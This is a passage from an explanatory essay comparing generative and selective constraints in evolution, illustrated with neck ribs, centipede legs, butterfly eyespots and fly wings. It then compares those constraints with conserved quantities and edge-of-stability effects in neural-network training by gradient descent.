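| Natural selection only | 0 | 0.060 | 0.084 | 0.094 | 0.1 |
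| Artificial push added | 0.1 | 0.220 | 0.268 | 0.287 | 0.3 |
| Artificial push removed | 0.3 | 0.180 | 0.132 | 0.113 | 0.1 |

In case A, the trait would keep its starting value throughout. But before the breeder intervenes, neither population is changing, so a biologist who only watched them could not tell them apart.

Strong internal selection can make case B look like case A. If the heritable variance were 0.02 and the pull were 30 times the deviation, the same artificial push would move the trait only from 0.01 to 0.03. An experimenter with imprecise measurements might see no response.

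The reversal also does not show that the pull is internal, because the response depends only on the sum of the two parts of β. A predator that eats animals with large traits could produce the same numbers. To separate the parts, a biologist has to repeat the experiment in different surroundings and see which part of the selection stays the same. In a laboratory without the external push of 0.3, for example, case B would settle at 0 instead of 0.1.

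With several traits, *G* becomes a table of their heritable variances and covariances, and a constraint can lie in a combination of traits. Suppose that two traits each have a heritable variance of 0.2 and that their covariance is also 0.2, so inherited changes always affect both equally. If selection pushes the first up by 0.3 and the second down by 0.3, the change in the first is

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.3) = 0,

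and the change in the second is also zero. Each trait would respond to selection on its own, but nothing can pull them apart. Measuring one trait at a time would miss this constraint.

### Four tests and what can mislead them

The example suggests two tests, applying artificial selection and then stopping it. A biologist can also examine the supply of variants more directly, by counting embryos or by breeding animals so that new mutations build up. In the breeding method, the biologist keeps many separate lines and starts each generation of each line from very few parents. Luck then matters more than small differences in fitness, so mildly harmful mutations can persist long enough to measure.

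| Test | Expected under generative constraint | Expected under selective constraint | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count embryos early | None begins the form | Some begin it, and fewer remain later | Embryos may die before the form is recognizable |
| Let mutations build up | No variation towards the form | Variation towards the form increases | Mutations that kill or sterilize still disappear |
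| Select artificially | No response | A response | The experiment may be too short, or the variants may die before anyone can choose them |
| Stop selecting | Nothing to reverse | The trait moves back | Combinations of genes that the breeder brought together may break up by themselves |

Heritable variance may be missing because mutation never supplies any, or because selection removed the variants before the biologist measured the population. The mutation test is needed to tell these cases apart. If new mutations restore the variation, the constraint is selective, even though *G* was close to zero at the start.

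Whether a constraint looks generative or selective also depends on which trait the biologist measures. *Evolutionary Constraints* demonstrates this with the tongues of iguanian lizards. Let *x* be the difference between a tongue's width and the best width, and let the lizard's success in catching prey be 1 − *x*². At *x* = 0, tongue width has heritable variance but is under no net selection, because a small change either way makes almost no difference to success. The lack of change therefore looks selective. If the biologist measures catching success in the same lizards, the lack of change looks generative. Success is under selection, since catching more prey is always better, but it has almost no heritable variance because its variance is roughly the variance of *x* multiplied by (2*x*)², which is zero at the best width. Width is the relevant trait for explaining why narrow tongues are missing,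 so that constraint is selective.

### Counting early: neck ribs, centipede legs and embryo models

Nearly all mammals, from mice to giraffes, have seven neck vertebrae, with sloths and manatees the exceptions. Humans sometimes develop a rib on the seventh neck vertebra, which makes it resemble the first vertebra of the chest. In 2006 Galis and colleagues examined X-rays of fetuses and infants that had died, and compared them with existing counts from infants and adults. They found that such changes are very common in early human development, and concluded that almost everyone who has them dies before reproducing.

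Some invented numbers show how comparing the dead with the living can measure selection. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 fetuses die before or soon after birth, and that 50 of these have neck ribs, compared with only 9 (1%) of the 900 survivors. Then 85% of the fetuses with neck ribs die (50 of 59), compared with 5% of those without them (50 of 941).

This evidence strongly favours a selective constraint on the number of neck vertebrae. The rib itself is probably not the cause of death. Galis and her colleagues thought that selection was indirect, because neck ribs tend to accompany major abnormalities elsewhere in the body. This fits the explanation she and other colleagues gave for the missing extra digit. However, some of the fetuses may have developed abnormally because of an illness or a poison rather than a mutation, in which case their deaths would not remove a relevant mutation from the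 population. This kind of selection can explain why mammals keep seven neck vertebrae only if inherited changes in the number have similar side effects.

Centipedes seem to be the opposite case. Adults have between 15 and 191 pairs of legs, depending on the species, and the number is almost always odd. In 1999 Arthur and Malcolm Farrow presented this as an example of developmental constraint. The argument is strongest for species in which the number varies between individuals. If animals with 47 and 49 pairs both thrive, it is hard to see why selection would remove those with 48, and the same pattern would have to repeat along the whole range.

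Counting adults cannot exclude that possibility, but embryos provide further evidence. Chipman, Arthur and Michael Akam later found that in one centipede the genes that lay out the trunk mark many of its segments two at a time. Adding segments in pairs would explain why the number of leg pairs changes in steps of two. The number has stayed odd even when it changed drastically. A Brazilian species, *Scolopendropsis duplicata*, has 39 or 43 pairs of legs, while its closest relatives have 21 or 23. But biologists have also reported a few abnormal adults with even numbers, so development can occasionally produce them, and the constraint is a strong bias rather than an absolute limit. It is not yet known whether early deaths further reduce the number of such adults.

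Biologists can follow development much more closely in stem-cell-based embryo models, which are clusters of stem cells that organize themselves into something like all or part of an embryo. A laboratory can grow dozens to thousands in an experiment, film them, and trace each outcome back to its beginning. Cao and colleagues report that simple models succeed in 70% to 95% of attempts. These include blastoids, which resemble a mammal embryo before it implants in the womb, and ordinary gastruloids, which reproduce some features of a later stage but look less like a real embryo. Complex models of a whole embryo with its supporting tissues usually succeed in 0.1% to 2% of attempts.

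Cao and colleagues suggest that this difference may reflect internal selection, because longer or more complicated development gives the parts more chances to disrupt one another. As with entrenched steps, the risks multiply. If each stage independently succeeded 80% of the time, a model with 21 stages would succeed in only about 1% of attempts.

But the failures may also come from the culture conditions. Careful changes to the culture medium greatly improved the success of human blastoids. A gastruloid may form organized somites and a neural tube only if the researcher adds a gel of supporting proteins at the right time. Without the gel, these structures do not form in an organized way, so the constraint on them is generative, and changing the surroundings removes it.

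Some embryo models form somites and a neural tube but lack a notochord, so the lower part of the tube does not develop properly. Cao and colleagues think this may stop the models from developing further. This looks more like internal selection, because one part develops badly when a neighbouring part is missing. But embryo models cannot reproduce, and those in one batch may all have the same genes. Their failures can show where selection might act on natural embryos, but do not change the genes of any population.

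### Selecting for mismatched eyespots and lopsided wings

The African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* has a row of eyespots on its wings, each with a white centre, a black disc and a gold ring. The sizes of different eyespots tend to vary together, and so do their colours. Patrícia Beldade, Paul Brakefield and colleagues selected some lines for two eyespots on the same wing to both grow or both shrink, and other lines for one to grow while the other shrank. The eyespots responded in every direction, so the tendency of their sizes to vary together did not prevent them from changing separately.

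In 2008 Cerisse Allen, Beldade, Brakefield and Bas Zwaan compared selection on eyespot size with selection on the proportions of gold and black. The colours of two eyespots readily changed together, but selection to make one more golden and the other blacker had no effect on the difference between them. This resembles the example in which two traits have equal variances and a covariance as large as those variances.

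The way eyespots develop offers an explanation. Cells at the centre of each eyespot send out a signal, and the surrounding cells take on a colour that depends on how much they receive. An eyespot's size depends on its own signal, which can vary separately from the others, but its colour depends on how the wing tissue responds, and the eyespots share that tissue. The researchers also reported that the pattern matched the diversity of related species.

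The result favours a generative constraint on mismatched colours. A selective explanation is less likely, because the breeders chose any mismatched butterflies as parents, and no predator or rival could stop those butterflies from breeding. However, the breeders would have missed any mismatched butterflies that died as embryos or caterpillars, and this one laboratory population may have lacked the necessary mutations. Allen's group had found similar patterns of visible variation in size and in colour at the start, so measuring the butterflies without breeding them would not have predicted the different outcomes.

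Carter, Osborne and Houle (2009), in *Heritability of Directional Asymmetry in Drosophila melanogaster*, report a failure even closer to case A. They tried to breed fruit flies whose posterior crossvein, a wing vein, sits in a consistently different place on the left and right wings. Fifteen generations of selection in two genetically distinct lines produced no significant response. The two wings grow from the same genes, so a mutation that moves a vein on one side may nearly always move it on the other.

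Carter and colleagues call the trait paradoxical because many animals do have consistent left-right differences that seem to have evolved. The response equation suggests one possible explanation. If the heritable variance is 0.005 and the breeder's push is 0.6, then after 15 generations the trait has moved by 0.005 × 0.6 × 15, or 0.045, which an experiment could easily miss. In nature, a steady push of only 0.001 would move the same trait by 0.5 in 100,000 generations. A failed breeding experiment can therefore show that variation is scarce without showing that evolution could never use it.

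### Stopping selection: the slope that went back

Larger fly wings have longer veins. If we plot the logarithms of vein length and wing size against each other, the points lie close to a straight line. Biologists call such a scaling relationship an allometry. The line's slope shows how quickly the vein lengthens as wings get larger, and its intercept shows how long the vein is at a given wing size. For one vein, the slope is nearly the same in 111 species of fruit flies and their relatives, whose lineages go back at least 50 million years. Many biologists had taken such constant slopes as a sign that development could not produce other slopes.

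A breeding experiment published in 2015 contradicted this. In only 26 generations of artificial selection on *Drosophila melanogaster*, the researchers moved the slope to the edge of the range found among the 111 species. When they stopped selecting, the slope quickly returned towards that of unselected flies, as in case B.

They had also selected on the intercept, and those flies kept their new intercept after selection stopped. The intercept lines had wings of more unusual shape than the slope lines, so if selection against odd wings had made the slope lines revert, the intercept lines should have reverted too. The researchers suggested internal selection instead. They proposed that the genes that changed the slope also affected other traits, and that these side effects made the flies do worse.

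The main weakness of this explanation is that nobody identified the other traits. The slope could also return without any selection. A breeder can steepen it by choosing large flies with long veins and small flies with short veins. This combines genes for large size with genes for long veins, but no fly's veins follow a new growth rule. Random mating then separates the genes again, and the slope falls back. The researchers estimated that this process could explain only a small part of the reversal.

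*Individual Cryptic Scaling Relationships and the Evolution of Animal Form* (Frankino, Bakota and colleagues, 2019) describes models in which each genotype has its own scaling relationship. Nobody can see this relationship in a single animal, because an animal reaches only one adult size. The slope across a population depends on how the hidden relationships differ and on how large each animal grows in its environment. To find out what artificial selection has changed, an experimenter could raise flies of the same genotype on different amounts of food and plot that genotype's scaling relationship.

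In another experiment, researchers selected for unusual combinations of forewing and hindwing size in a butterfly in which the two sizes have a strong genetic correlation. The relationship between the sizes changed quickly, so development did not prevent the change. In mating experiments in a natural environment, males with ordinary proportions then did much better than males with the new ones.

The constraint on these proportions is therefore selective, and this time the biologists observed the selection directly. But results from one environment can't show whether that selection is internal. Badly matched wings might impair a male's flight in every environment, or they might matter only where males have to compete in a certain way.

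### Fly wings over 40 million years

Breeding experiments last tens of generations, but the constraints they are meant to explain have lasted millions of years. Houle, Bolstad and colleagues (2017), in *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*, compared the two timescales. They recorded the positions of 12 points where veins meet on each of more than 50,000 wings, from over 100 species of the fruit fly family, and used them to calculate wing size and 20 independent measures of shape.

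They then compared three kinds of variation in the same measures. *M* is the variation that new mutations add in each generation, estimated from 12,075 wings of inbred flies in which mutations had built up. *G* is the heritable variation within one Florida population, estimated from 17,323 wings. *R* is the rate at which species have diverged.

Mutation produced variation in at least 18 independent directions, and every aspect of the wing that Houle and colleagues measured had evolved, so these wings are not like case A. But they had changed extremely slowly. The variance that separates species after a million years equals the variance that mutation supplies in 187 generations. If flies have about ten generations a year, mutation could have supplied that variance more than 50,000 times over in those million years.

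The slow rate points to selection. But the directions in which mutation adds most variation were also the directions in which species had diverged most, and the match was almost proportional, so twice the variation from mutation went with about twice the divergence. This looks like a bias in production. Related species also resembled each other closely, which would not happen if every species kept returning to one shared best shape. Houle and colleagues compared the combination with the predictions of several models, including these:

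| Model | Rate of divergence | Effect of doubling the variation from mutation | Resemblance between related species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone (drift) | High | Divergence doubles | High |
| Selection whose direction fluctuates | High | Divergence quadruples | High |
| Selection towards a best shape that slowly wanders | Low | Almost none | High |
| Observed in fly wings | Low | Divergence about doubles | High |

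None of the models they considered fitted all three observations. They suggested that limited supply could still explain them if most mutations that alter the wing also harm the fly in other ways, making those mutations unusable for evolution. The useful supply would then be much smaller than the measured one. But the proportional match would hold only if roughly the same fraction of the mutations affecting each aspect of the wing were harmful, which they found implausible.

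They were able to test part of this. If every mutation that moves the wing in any direction but the favoured one is harmful, the usable variation within the wing falls about tenfold. That reduction is far too small to explain the slow rate, but side effects on parts of the fly they did not measure could reduce the usable variation further.

Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Fly wing evolution explained by a neutral model with mutational pleiotropy*, replied that the proportional match was an artefact. Comparing *M* and *R* requires choosing directions along which to measure both. Houle and colleagues had derived these directions from the average of *M* and *R*, which favours directions the two share. When Jiang and Zhang simulated evolution in which *M* and *R* were unrelated, this method still produced a correlation above 0.6. They then reanalysed the fly data using directions derived from *M*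 alone, and the slope of the relationship on logarithmic scales fell from about 1 to 0.54. At that slope, a tenfold increase in variation from mutation goes with only about 3.5 times as much divergence.

They also proposed a model with the kind of side effects Houle and colleagues had in mind. Selection does not act directly on the position of the wing veins, but each mutation that moves a vein has a 50% chance of affecting each of *n* other traits, which stabilizing selection keeps near their best values. Ignoring side effects too slight to matter, only a fraction 0.5ⁿ of these mutations can spread. With *n* = 15, that is about one in 33,000, which explains the slow rate. The veins have no best position to return to, so species that separated long ago remain different.

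The model can also produce a slope near 0.5. Jiang and Zhang assumed that vein positions affected by more mutations are tied to more other traits, with *n* rising by 2 when the number of mutations rises 16-fold. The fraction of mutations that can spread then falls to a quarter, so 16 times as many mutations yield only 4 times as many that can spread. Since 4 is the square root of 16, the slope is 0.5.

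Jiang and Zhang's criticism of the method is convincing, and their model shows that selection on side effects could produce all three observations without the implausible equality. The model's agreement with the slope of 0.54 is weaker evidence, because the slope follows almost directly from how fast they assumed *n* rises. They give reasons to expect some rise and note that other settings would also work, but nobody has counted the other traits.

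### Looking for the harmful side effects

If harmful side effects constrain the wing's evolution, flies with unusual wings should tend to be less healthy in other ways. Rohner and Berger (2025), in *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*, looked for this link in *Sepsis punctum*, a small fly that breeds in dung. They raised 71 genetic lines at nine temperatures between 15 and 31 °C and measured lifespan, speed of development, survival of the young, body size and early reproduction. They kept the flies in small vials, where flying well would make little difference.

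Some lines did better than others on several measures at once, so the experiment could detect differences in general health. These differences were not significantly related to wing shape, and lines with unusual wings were not detectably less healthy than lines with average ones. Rohner and Berger conclude that their data do not support the side-effect explanation, but warn that the experiment had limited power to detect weaker links.

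Another reason for caution is that the 71 lines came from wild populations, where selection had already removed many of the most harmful mutations. The explanation requires most new mutations to be harmful, including those that never become common enough to appear in a wild sample, so the same test would be more informative on lines that had accumulated new mutations.

Rohner and Berger also extended the comparison between supply and divergence to 933 species of flies, whose lineages go back 185 million years. They used the mutation data and also measured how development varies by chance, as they had in *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution* (2023). A fly's left and right wings have the same genes and surroundings, so small differences between them show which changes in wing shape arise most easily during development.

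Both measures predicted the directions of divergence, with slopes of 0.66 for mutation and 0.61 for differences between left and right. Rohner and Berger took their directions from a separate set of measurements on a related species, to limit the bias that Jiang and Zhang had found. So the match between the supply of variants and divergence holds with a fairer method, though it is less than proportional. But divergence was still about 10,000 times slower than drift alone would produce, even on the cautious assumption of one generation a year. If a shortage of variants limited the rate, wings should also have changed faster in the directions that development produces most easily, and they did not.

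Cai (2026), in *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*, argues that selection on wing size may be a sufficient explanation, without hidden side effects. Many mutations that alter a wing's shape also alter its size. If selection removes those that make the wing too large or too small, it also removes much of the variation in shape, even if shape itself doesn't affect the fly's fitness.

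Cai checked for signs of such selection by dividing *G* by *M* for each trait. This ratio measures how much heritable variation a population retains for each unit that mutation adds. Without selection, it should be about equal for all traits. In the fruit fly data, it was 72 for wing size, the lowest of all the traits, and had a median of 347 for the 24 measures of shape. Case B predicts this pattern because selection keeps removing the variants in size that mutation supplies.

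Cai then simulated 20 populations of 500 flies for 20,000 generations, with the real pattern of mutations and selection only on size. The directions in which shape diverged matched the directions in which mutation varied. Under strong selection on size, every measure of shape diverged about 100 times more slowly than under drift, but the real wings diverged more than 10,000 times more slowly. Selection on size therefore explains the direction of change well but only part of the slowness, unless real selection is much stronger or acts on other traits too. Cai also found that the real *G* spreads its variation over more directions than the model predicts, and takes this to mean that other factors contribute.

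It is also unclear whether selection on wing size is internal. Cai notes that flight depends on wing size relative to body mass. A wing too small for its fly's body is a poor match in most environments, like the small heart in a big animal. But if cold or wind changes which wing size is best, part of the selection is external. The simulations include only the total selection on size, so they do not distinguish these cases.

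### Has past selection shaped the supply of variants?

All of these explanations take the pattern of mutation as given and concern how selection acts on it. Rohner and Berger favour the view that selection has shaped the pattern itself. Selection might have led mutations to change the size and shape of a fly's wing together, just as it might lead them to change a lizard's tongue and throat muscles together. The directions of mutation would then match the directions of divergence because the same selection produced both. Houle and colleagues had also considered this view, but noted that more explicit models generally cast doubt on it, since mutation can also evolve away from the pattern that selection favours.

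Rohner and Berger tested the idea indirectly. Across 127 species, wing shape changed regularly with size, along directions in which it varies a great deal in both development and evolution, which supports their view. But when they removed the effect of size, the match between mutation and divergence remained just as strong, with a slope of 0.71. If past selection shaped the supply of variants, it must have done so through more than the relationship between size and shape.

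The butterflies' eyespots may likewise share one response to the colour signal because butterflies with matching eyespots once left more young. Artificial selection can show that a population now lacks the variants for mismatched colours, but not why it lacks them. To test the cause, researchers would have to select for certain combinations of traits over many generations, then let new mutations accumulate and check whether these had become more likely to produce those combinations. A change in existing heritable variation (*G*) would not be enough, because selection can alter *G* by removing variants without changing which ones development produces.

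## Does gradient descent have the same split between what is reachable and what is selected?

A small neural network is much easier to examine than fly evolution, because nobody can rerun 40 million years to see which wings development could have produced. In the network, a little algebra shows which points training can reach from a given start and whether it can stay there. Training may be able to reach a point but not stay there, or stay at a point it cannot reach, much as production and survival can differ in animals.

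### A network with two parameters

Consider a network that multiplies its input by a number *a* and then by a number *b*. We train it on one example, with an input of 1 and a correct output of 1. Its output is then *ab*, and its loss is

½(*ab* − 1)².

This is zero whenever *ab* = 1, so (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) are all perfect solutions, along with infinitely many others.

If *r* is the error, *ab* − 1, and η is the step size, a step of gradient descent subtracts η*br* from *a* and η*ar* from *b*. When the steps are very small, this changes *a*² and *b*² by the same amount, −2η*abr*, so *a*² − *b*² stays constant throughout training.

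At (1.25, 0.25), *a*² − *b*² is 1.5. Training from there with very small steps keeps this difference at 1.5 and has to end where *ab* = 1, at about (1.41, 0.71). Training from (2.2, 0.2), where the difference is 4.8, ends at about (2.24, 0.45). Both endpoints have zero loss, but neither start can lead to the other's endpoint.

The same limit applies to a range of starts. If *a* and *b* both start between −0.5 and 0.5, *a*² − *b*² lies between −0.25 and 0.25, and both parameters are between 0.94 and 1.06 in size at any perfect solution that training reaches. None of these starts can therefore reach the perfect solution (2, 0.5). A few do not lead to any perfect solution. From (0.5, −0.5), for example, the parameters shrink towards (0, 0), where the loss is ½ and the gradient is zero, so training stalls.

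Training also has to be able to stay at a solution. Whether it can depends on the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss at that point. If we picture the loss as a valley with the perfect solutions along its floor, sharpness measures how tightly the walls curve upwards. In this network the sharpness of a perfect solution is *a*² + *b*², which is 2.5 at (1.41, 0.71) and 5.2 at (2.24, 0.45).

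If the parameters are slightly off the valley floor, each step multiplies their distance from it by about

1 − η × sharpness.

With a step size of 0.5, the factor at the flatter solution is −0.25, so each step takes the parameters across the floor and leaves them four times closer to it. At the sharper solution the factor is −1.6. A distance of 0.001 grows to about 0.1 in ten steps, so training cannot settle there even though the loss is zero. In general, training can settle only where the sharpness is below 2/η, which is 4 for a step size of 0.5 and 20 for a step size of 0.1.

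Large steps also change *a*² − *b*². Each step multiplies it by exactly 1 − η²*r*², which is almost 1 when η is tiny but can be much less when η is 0.5. The table shows where training ends for different step sizes.

| Start | Step size | *a*² − *b*² at start | *a*² − *b*² at end | Endpoint | Sharpness at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.25, 0.25) | Very small | 1.5 | 1.5 | (1.41, 0.71) | 2.5 |
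| (1.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.32 | (1.36, 0.73) | 2.4 |
| (2.2, 0.2) | Very small | 4.8 | 4.8 | (2.24, 0.45) | 5.2 |
| (2.2, 0.2) | 0.1 | 4.8 | 4.78 | (2.23, 0.45) | 5.2 |
| (2.2, 0.2) | 0.5 | 4.8 | 1.48 | (1.41, 0.71) | 2.5 |

In the last run, the parameters overshoot the valley floor several times, and *a*² − *b*² falls with each overshoot. Training then settles almost exactly at the flatter solution, which very small steps could not have reached from the same starting point.

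### What each part resembles

The conserved quantity resembles a generative constraint because it keeps training from reaching some solutions, rather than rejecting them after they are tried. A network that starts at (1.25, 0.25) and takes very small steps never reaches (2.24, 0.45), although the loss there is zero. The pond snails whose mothers determine which way they coil are similar, because their starting point also determines the outcome.

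The loss resembles external selection because it measures how well the network fits its data. If the correct output changed from 1 to 2, the best solutions would have *ab* = 2, but gradient descent with very small steps would still leave *a*² − *b*² unchanged.

Instability in training resembles internal selection. At (2.24, 0.45) the network fits its data perfectly, but training with a step size of 0.5 drives it away from that point because *a* and *b* are too unequal for steps that large.

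The research on these mechanisms was not about embryos, so the comparison is an analogy. Heylighen (1993), in an entry for the Principia Cybernetica project, makes a similar point about instability, though he was not discussing gradient descent. He describes the stability of a structure as a selection criterion that is "purely internal to the configuration", and treats both selection for stability and Darwinian selection as forms of natural selection.

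### Conserved quantities in larger networks

Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, extended the result for *a*² − *b*² to networks with many layers whose units are either linear or ReLUs, which pass on positive signals and turn negative ones into zero. They proved that, with infinitely small training steps, the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights stays constant for each unit between the input and the output.

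The usual ways of choosing starting weights make these differences small, so the layers of a trained network end up similar in size. A network with one huge layer and one tiny layer could compute the same outputs, but training does not normally reach it.

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, used the two-parameter network as their first example. They defined a conservation law as a quantity that stays constant from every starting point and for every possible data set. In this network, every training example pushes the parameters along the direction (*b*, *a*) or directly against it, and very small moves of this kind leave *a*² − *b*² unchanged. They also showed that, for several kinds of network, there are no independent laws beyond those already known.

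The comparison with generative constraint is reasonable because the limit is required to hold for every data set. A limit that held for only one might just reflect which solutions have low loss on that data set, whereas one that holds for all of them has to come from the structure of the network and the training rule, just as a developmental constraint comes from the developmental system.

Real training takes steps of finite size, so the laws hold only approximately. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) gives an upper limit on the expected drift. With a constant step size, this limit grows in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the step size. If steps are ten times smaller and training needs ten times as many, the limit is ten times lower.

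Not all current networks have such laws. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that a layer built with GELU or SiLU units, which are smooth relatives of the ReLU, has no conserved quantities of interest. A layer with SwiGLU units, which multiply two signals together and are common in language models, has one conserved quantity for each unit. The attention layers that let a language model relate words to one another also have conserved quantities. A modest change in a unit's design can therefore add or remove a constraint on what training can reach.

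Tran and colleagues then trained image networks and language models with the Qwen-3 design, running each setting ten times. The conserved quantities drifted faster at larger step sizes, in line with the predicted limit. But their proofs treat one block at a time and do not cover stacks of layers or layer normalization, a common operation that rescales the signals between layers.

They also trained with ordinary gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. A crude version of AdamW would move *a* and *b* by equal amounts at each step. While both are positive, it would preserve *a* − *b* instead of *a*² − *b*², and training from (1.25, 0.25) would end at about (1.62, 0.62). Changing the optimizer can change which perfect solution training reaches, even if the loss function stays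 the same.

### Stability in larger networks

Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, tested the limit on sharpness directly. They trained small networks on 1,000 images at a time until the loss was almost zero, and measured the sharpness of the solutions. These are some of their averages over five runs:

| Step size | Highest stable sharpness | Measured, clothing images | Measured, photographs |
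|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

No average is above the limit, and most are just below it. Stability explains why no network ended above the limit but not why so few ended far below it, since flatter solutions existed. Wu and colleagues suggest that sharp solutions may be far more numerous. If so, the outcome depends both on the relative numbers of sharp and flat solutions and on which solutions are stable. Similarly, some of Dawkins's biomorphs are common only because random mutation produces them often.

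In another experiment, they trained networks with a step size of 0.1 until the sharpness was almost 20, then continued from the same point with step sizes of 0.3 and 0.5. The sharpness limits for stability at these larger step sizes are about 6.7 and 4, and training moved away from the point, as predicted. Biologists usually don't have such a clean test, because nobody can assemble an adult animal of a missing form to see whether it lives. A researcher can set a network's parameters to any values, and so can start training at a solution that it never finds by itself. If training stays there, the solution is missing because training doesn't reach it, and if training leaves, the solution is unstable.

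Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small random batch of examples, and this makes stability harder to achieve. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a single parameter *x* and a loss that is the average of two examples' losses. Near *x* = 0, both examples have a loss of *x*². Near *x* = 1, one has a loss of 0.1(*x* − 1)² and the other 1.9(*x* − 1)². The average loss has a curvature of 2 in both places, so ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 0.7 can settle at either. But if each step uses one example chosen at random, a step near *x* = 1 multiplies *x* − 1 by either 0.86 or −1.66. One step of each kind increases the distance from *x* = 1 by about 43%, so training moves away and settles at *x* = 0, where each step multiplies *x* by −0.4 whichever example it uses. Stability therefore also requires the curvature to be similar across examples.

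Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked sharpness during training. It tended to rise until it reached 2/η. The parameters then began to swing more and more widely, and the loss jumped. After that, the sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η, and the loss kept falling over longer periods despite going up and down from step to step. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the "edge of stability".

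Reducing the step size partway through training raised the limit on sharpness from 200 to 300, and the sharpness immediately began to climb towards the new limit. This resembles a missing form appearing in an animal population after selection is relaxed. Training could reach sharper regions all along, but instability had kept it out of them. In a photograph classifier trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to more than 2,200.

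Cohen and colleagues do not claim that sharpness affects how well a network handles new data. Instability can therefore determine which solutions survive without favouring the more useful ones. This makes it less like internal selection, in which the organisms that survive are those that work.

The two-parameter network reproduces only part of this behaviour. With a step size of 0.5, it ended at a sharpness of about 2.5, well below the limit of 4. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) noted that simple models often show such a gap, and constructed a small function whose training ends just below the limit.

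For Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, the limit applies to sharpness measured after Adam rescales each parameter's step. The limit also depends on momentum, the share of earlier steps that carries over into the next one. According to *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), a momentum of β raises the limit by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β). This factor is 19 when β is 0.9, so Adam can settle in sharper places than an optimizer without momentum could.

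Language models also approach the edge of stability. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that sharpness rises towards the limit in GPT-style models trained with AdamW. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,000 saved states from over 100 training runs of models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. From each state, they simulated further training on a simplified version of the loss with various step sizes. For many states, the largest step size that kept the simulation stable was close to the one the training run was using.

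The models moved away from the edge when the step size became small enough, and they did not reach it when the batches were too small. Some runs with very large steps went far beyond the edge and kept training, but ended with a higher loss. Cai and colleagues also found that sharpness alone does not set the limit, because differences between batches matter too. So instability constrains language models of this size, but not in every run or at every stage.

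### Where the comparison fails

Unlike internal selection, instability depends on the step size, which is a property of the training procedure rather than the solution. For example, the solution at (2.24, 0.45) is stable with a step size of 0.1 but unstable with 0.5.

Instability also depends on the data, though not on how well the network fits them. If the input and the correct output were both 2, the same pairs of *a* and *b* would still fit perfectly, but each would be four times as sharp. Even the flattest, (1, 1), would have a sharpness of 8, so training with a step size of 0.5 could not settle anywhere. Arthur came to see internal and external selection as ends of a continuum because fitness can depend on the environment to any degree, and it seems that instability should also be treated as a matter of degree.

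Whether an unstable solution counts as reachable depends on how "reachable" is defined. If training must be able to settle at a solution, unstable solutions are unreachable, and instability looks like a generative constraint. Instability looks like a selective constraint if training only has to pass through the solution. Wu and colleagues describe stable solutions both as "accessible" to an optimizer and as the ones it "selects". Biologists have the same difficulty classifying embryos that die before their form is recognizable.

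The perfect solutions of the two-parameter network all return the input unchanged. They are like different genotypes that develop into the same phenotype, so the example by itself does not show that these limits affect what a network does. In larger networks the limits can affect it, because solutions with zero training error can perform very differently on new data.

A larger problem for the comparison is that a training run has no population. It has one set of parameters, which changes step by step and does not reproduce. When large steps move the parameters away from (2.24, 0.45), no other solution becomes more common. In this respect, training is more like the development of a single embryo than the evolution of a species. Training a thousand networks from different starting points would not change this, because none of them would reproduce.

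The most serious difference is that mutations are undirected, whereas gradient descent calculates each step from the loss, without trying other moves and discarding them. With a step size of 0.5, the first step from (1.25, 0.25) goes to about (1.34, 0.68) and reduces the loss from 0.24 to 0.004. Random batches add some chance, but each step still goes in a direction that reduces the loss on its batch.

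For this reason, the calculation with *p* and *s* from the example of 1,000 eggs has no direct counterpart in gradient descent. In that example, we could change how many C embryos survived without changing how many began to develop. In gradient descent, changing the loss also changes which solutions training visits. If the correct output becomes 2, very small steps from (1.25, 0.25) lead to about (1.70, 1.18), a point that training towards an output of 1 would never have visited. Only the conserved quantity does not depend on the data. The comparison should fit better when a procedure produces candidates first and evaluates them afterwards, as in random sampling of networks and some reinforcement learning.

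### Riegler's extension to artificial life

Programs that evolve by mutation and selection avoid both problems, because they have populations and blind mutations. Riegler (2008) extended internal selection to such programs in *Natural or Internal Selection?*. He thinks internal selection arises when the parts of a system come to depend on one another, so that changing one part usually disrupts others. This restricts which states the system can move to next, which he calls canalization.

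His simplest example is an artificial creature that must put food in its mouth with its hand. If a mutation changes the size of the hand but not the body, or the reverse, the creature may no longer be able to feed itself. If each feature changes independently with probability *p* when the creature reproduces, the probability that *n* features change together is *p*ⁿ. For three features and a *p* of 0.01, that is one in a million. If one regulatory gene controls all three, the probability that a single mutation changes them together is one in a hundred.

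Riegler uses this example to explain canalization, but it contains both kinds of constraint. Without the regulatory gene, mutation produces creatures whose hands and bodies don't match, and they starve, which is a selective constraint. With the gene, hand and body usually change together, so mismatched creatures seldom appear, which is largely a generative constraint. Like Whyte, Riegler conflates the two, using "internal selection" for both the removal of creatures that do not work and the rules that keep such creatures from arising.

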